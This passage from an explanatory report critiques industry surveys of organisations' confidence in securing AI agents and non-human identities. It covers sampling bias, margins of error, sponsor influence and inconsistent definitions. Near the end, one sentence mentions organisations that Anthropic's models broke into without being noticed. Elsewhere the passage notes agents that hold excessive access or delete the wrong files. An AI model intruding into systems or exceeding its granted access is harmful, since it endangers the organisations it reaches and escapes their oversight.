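The samples also differed. Delinea surveyed only people whose organisations were already using or piloting AI, and they may have been more inclined to defend the decision to use it. Okta surveyed executives, who answer to their boards for all of security, while the Alliance's surveys were open to IT and security professionals more generally.

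Small changes in wording may also affect the results. The Alliance found that 8 percent of respondents were highly confident in "legacy" identity systems and, about a month later, that 18 percent were highly confident in "current" ones. Random samples of this size would seldom differ by 10 points by chance. If the questionnaire for Oasis used the word "legacy", it may have encouraged low ratings, because the word implies that a system is out of date. The two questions also covered slightly different risks.

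### Confidence compared with practice

Several surveys asked the same people how confident they were and what they actually did. When both answers come from the same group, simple arithmetic gives the smallest possible overlap. In the Token Security survey, 68 percent had high confidence in their view of their agents, and 82 percent had discovered agents they did not know about in the past year. At least half of the respondents must therefore have said both:

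*68 + 82 − 100 = 50*

Eighty-two percent of enterprises had discovered agents they previously did not know about, though the press release says they "have" unknown agents. Some may have found the agents because their monitoring had improved. Still, 41 percent had made such a discovery more than once, which suggests they lacked a clear view of what was running.

Delinea's respondents were similarly inconsistent. While 87 percent said their identity security was ready to support AI-driven automation at scale, 46 percent said their governance of identities around AI systems was deficient, so at least 33 percent must have given both answers. Delinea also contrasts the 82 percent who were very confident of finding non-human identities with the roughly 30 percent who check how those identities are used in real time. This is weaker evidence of inconsistency, since a nightly scan could find most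 accounts without real-time checks.

In the Aembit survey, 57 percent of respondents were moderately or highly confident that their agents' access was suitably limited. Yet 74 percent agreed that agents often receive more access than they need, and a third did not know how often their agents' credentials were rotated. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Identity and Access Gaps in the Age of Autonomous AI* (2026) concludes that organizations' confidence often exceeds the maturity of their controls.

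People may also know about a weakness and accept it. Delinea found that 73 percent of respondents thought permanent access for agents and other non-human identities increased risk, while 74 percent thought such access was necessary to keep systems running, so at least 47 percent held both views. Long-lived credentials were the most common way to grant access, at 35 percent, compared with 17 percent for access granted only when needed. Ninety percent of organisations put at least some pressure on their security teams to loosen controls for AI.

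### Is confidence rising or falling?

The Alliance's surveys for Astrix and Oasis come closest to repeating a question. The share of organisations highly confident of preventing attacks through non-human identities was 15 percent in June 2024 and 12 percent in August and September 2025. For random samples of 818 and 383, chance alone could easily produce a difference of up to about 4 points, so the 3-point drop does not establish a decline.

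The lower answers are even harder to compare. *CSA and Astrix Research* (Berger, 2024) lists the 2024 options as "high", "moderate", "somewhat" and "not confident". The 2026 press release uses the phrase "low or moderate" confidence, so "low" might correspond to "somewhat", "not confident" or both. The surveys also had different sponsors, and Oasis helped write the questions for the later one.

The 18 percent from the Strata survey answers a question about managing agents with current identity systems, not preventing attacks, and the Alliance asked it only a few weeks after the Oasis survey. Adding that figure would give a misleading appearance of recovery.

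Netskope (2026), a security vendor, asked respondents whether they were more or less confident in defending AI systems than they had been 12 months earlier. More of them had gained confidence than lost it, with 31 percent somewhat more confident and a smaller group significantly more confident. The report's heading, "Confidence is slipping", refers to the 29 percent who felt less confident. The question covered attacks on AI systems in general, so the results are weak evidence of confidence in securing non-human identities in particular.

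### What a margin of error leaves out

If the 383 respondents in the Oasis survey were a random sample of organisations, the margin of error for the 79 percent would follow from a standard formula, where *p* is the share who gave an answer and *n* is the number of respondents:

*1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n) = 1.96 × √(0.79 × 0.21 / 383) ≈ 0.041*

The margin of error is about 4 points either way, so the true share would probably lie between 75 and 83 percent. The factor 1.96 corresponds to 95 percent confidence, meaning about 95 of every 100 random samples would give a range containing the true share.

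The Alliance says only that its respondents were IT and security professionals from organisations of various sizes and locations, who answered online. It does not say it chose them at random. People who worry about non-human identities may be more likely to open a survey about them, and the formula does not account for that.

Suppose there are 1,000 organisations, of which 650 have low or moderate confidence and 350 do not. If 20 percent of the first group and 10 percent of the second answer the survey, there will be 130 responses from the first and 35 from the second. The survey result would be that 130 out of 165, or 79 percent, have low or moderate confidence, when the true figure is 65 percent. That error is more than three times the 4-point margin of error. A larger survey with the same response rates would give the same wrong answer with a smaller margin of error.

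Delinea surveyed 2,001 IT decision-makers whose organisations already use or pilot AI. If they were a random sample of that group, the margin of error around the survey's 82 percent figure would be less than 2 points. Even then, the figure would not necessarily apply to enterprises in general.

The surveys also tend to report results as percentages of organisations, although each answer comes from one person. An engineer may not know what the identity team does, so the 33 percent who did not know how often their organisations rotated agents' credentials may include people at firms that rotate them every week.

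### Sponsors and definitions

Oasis, Strata, Aembit and Token Security each paid for their survey and wrote the questionnaire with the Alliance's analysts. The Alliance analyzed the results itself. This arrangement lets a vendor choose questions about the problems its products address, though it does not make the answers false. SANS also had sponsors, but Greene says they had no part in the design, data collection or analysis.

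Sponsors can use almost any result to support the case for buying identity software, so it isn't obvious which answers they would want. Oasis presents low confidence as a reason to automate the management of identities. Delinea finds weak controls despite high confidence, presents this as a paradox, and recommends better discovery and an end to permanent access. The choice of questions and headlines therefore deserves more suspicion than the direction of the results.

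Okta's report found that half of the firms with "advanced" governance could revoke an agent's access within minutes, compared with 26 percent of all firms. But respondents rated their own firms, and the definition of "advanced" included automated, real-time access controls. The comparison is therefore partly circular, because firms with those controls should be able to revoke access quickly.

The surveys also count different things. Most respondents to the Oasis survey counted service accounts, API keys or tokens, and chatbots as AI identities. An agent with three API keys could therefore count as one identity at one firm and four at another. SANS counts automation bots as non-human identities. In the Strata survey, 58 percent of respondents estimated they had 1 to 100 agents, and the Alliance says the estimates show confusion about what counts as an autonomous agent.

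Estimates of how far non-human identities outnumber human ones vary for similar reasons. Berger wrote in 2024 that the ratio is often 20 to 1. Delinea cites an analysts' estimate of 46 to 1 from about the same time, and a later one of 82 to 1. Real growth may explain some of the later increase, but it cannot explain the gap between the two earlier estimates.

### When low confidence is a sign of awareness

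A better-protected firm may report lower confidence in securing its API keys. For example, a security chief whose firm has never counted its 400 keys might believe there are about 50, all under control. The security chief of another firm with 400 keys might be less confident because an inventory has just found them all, even though the firm has begun to cancel those that nobody needs.

Okta's results partly fit this pattern. Among executives who were fully confident that they knew where their agents were, roughly 80 percent were still highly concerned about excessive access, perhaps because they had also seen how much those agents could reach.

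Security professionals also seldom say they are highly confident. In the 2024 survey, only about a quarter were highly confident of preventing attacks through human identities, which firms have managed for far longer, compared with 15 percent for non-human identities. This 10-point gap is a better measure of the particular difficulty of securing non-human identities than the 15 percent alone, because the same people answered both questions.

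Low confidence can be accurate. A respondent whose firm has no inventory, no policy and no quick way to revoke a key has good reason to doubt that it could prevent an attack. The surveys mostly publish totals for each question, so readers cannot tell whether respondents with low confidence are well-informed pessimists or work at firms that really are exposed.

### Reported incidents are not a count of breaches

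Incident rates varied widely across the several surveys that asked about them. SANS found that 55 percent of organisations had at least one identity-related attack that led to unauthorised access in the past 12 months. Sophos' *The State of Identity Security 2026* (2026) covers 5,000 IT and cybersecurity leaders in 17 countries, and Security Management gives its figure as 71 percent. In the Token Security survey, 65 percent reported an incident related to AI agents. In 2024, Berger reported that nearly one in five organisations had had a security incident related to non-human identities.

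These figures cannot form a series because they measure different things. The SANS and Sophos totals include attacks on human accounts, such as phishing. The Token Security figure covers agents, but an agent can cause an incident without an attacker or a stolen credential, for example by deleting the wrong file. A firm that reported a minor incident also counts the same as one that lost its customer database.

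All of these survey results also depend on what respondents noticed, remembered and were willing to report. Two of the organisations that Anthropic's models broke into had not noticed, so both could honestly have reported no breach in a survey. A firm with good monitoring may report more intrusions than a careless competitor that suffers just as many, because it detects more of them.

None of these surveys tested whether security chiefs' confidence in preventing attacks predicts fewer breaches. To do that, researchers would have to record each firm's confidence first, then count its confirmed breaches over the following year, using one definition of a breach and evidence such as access logs.
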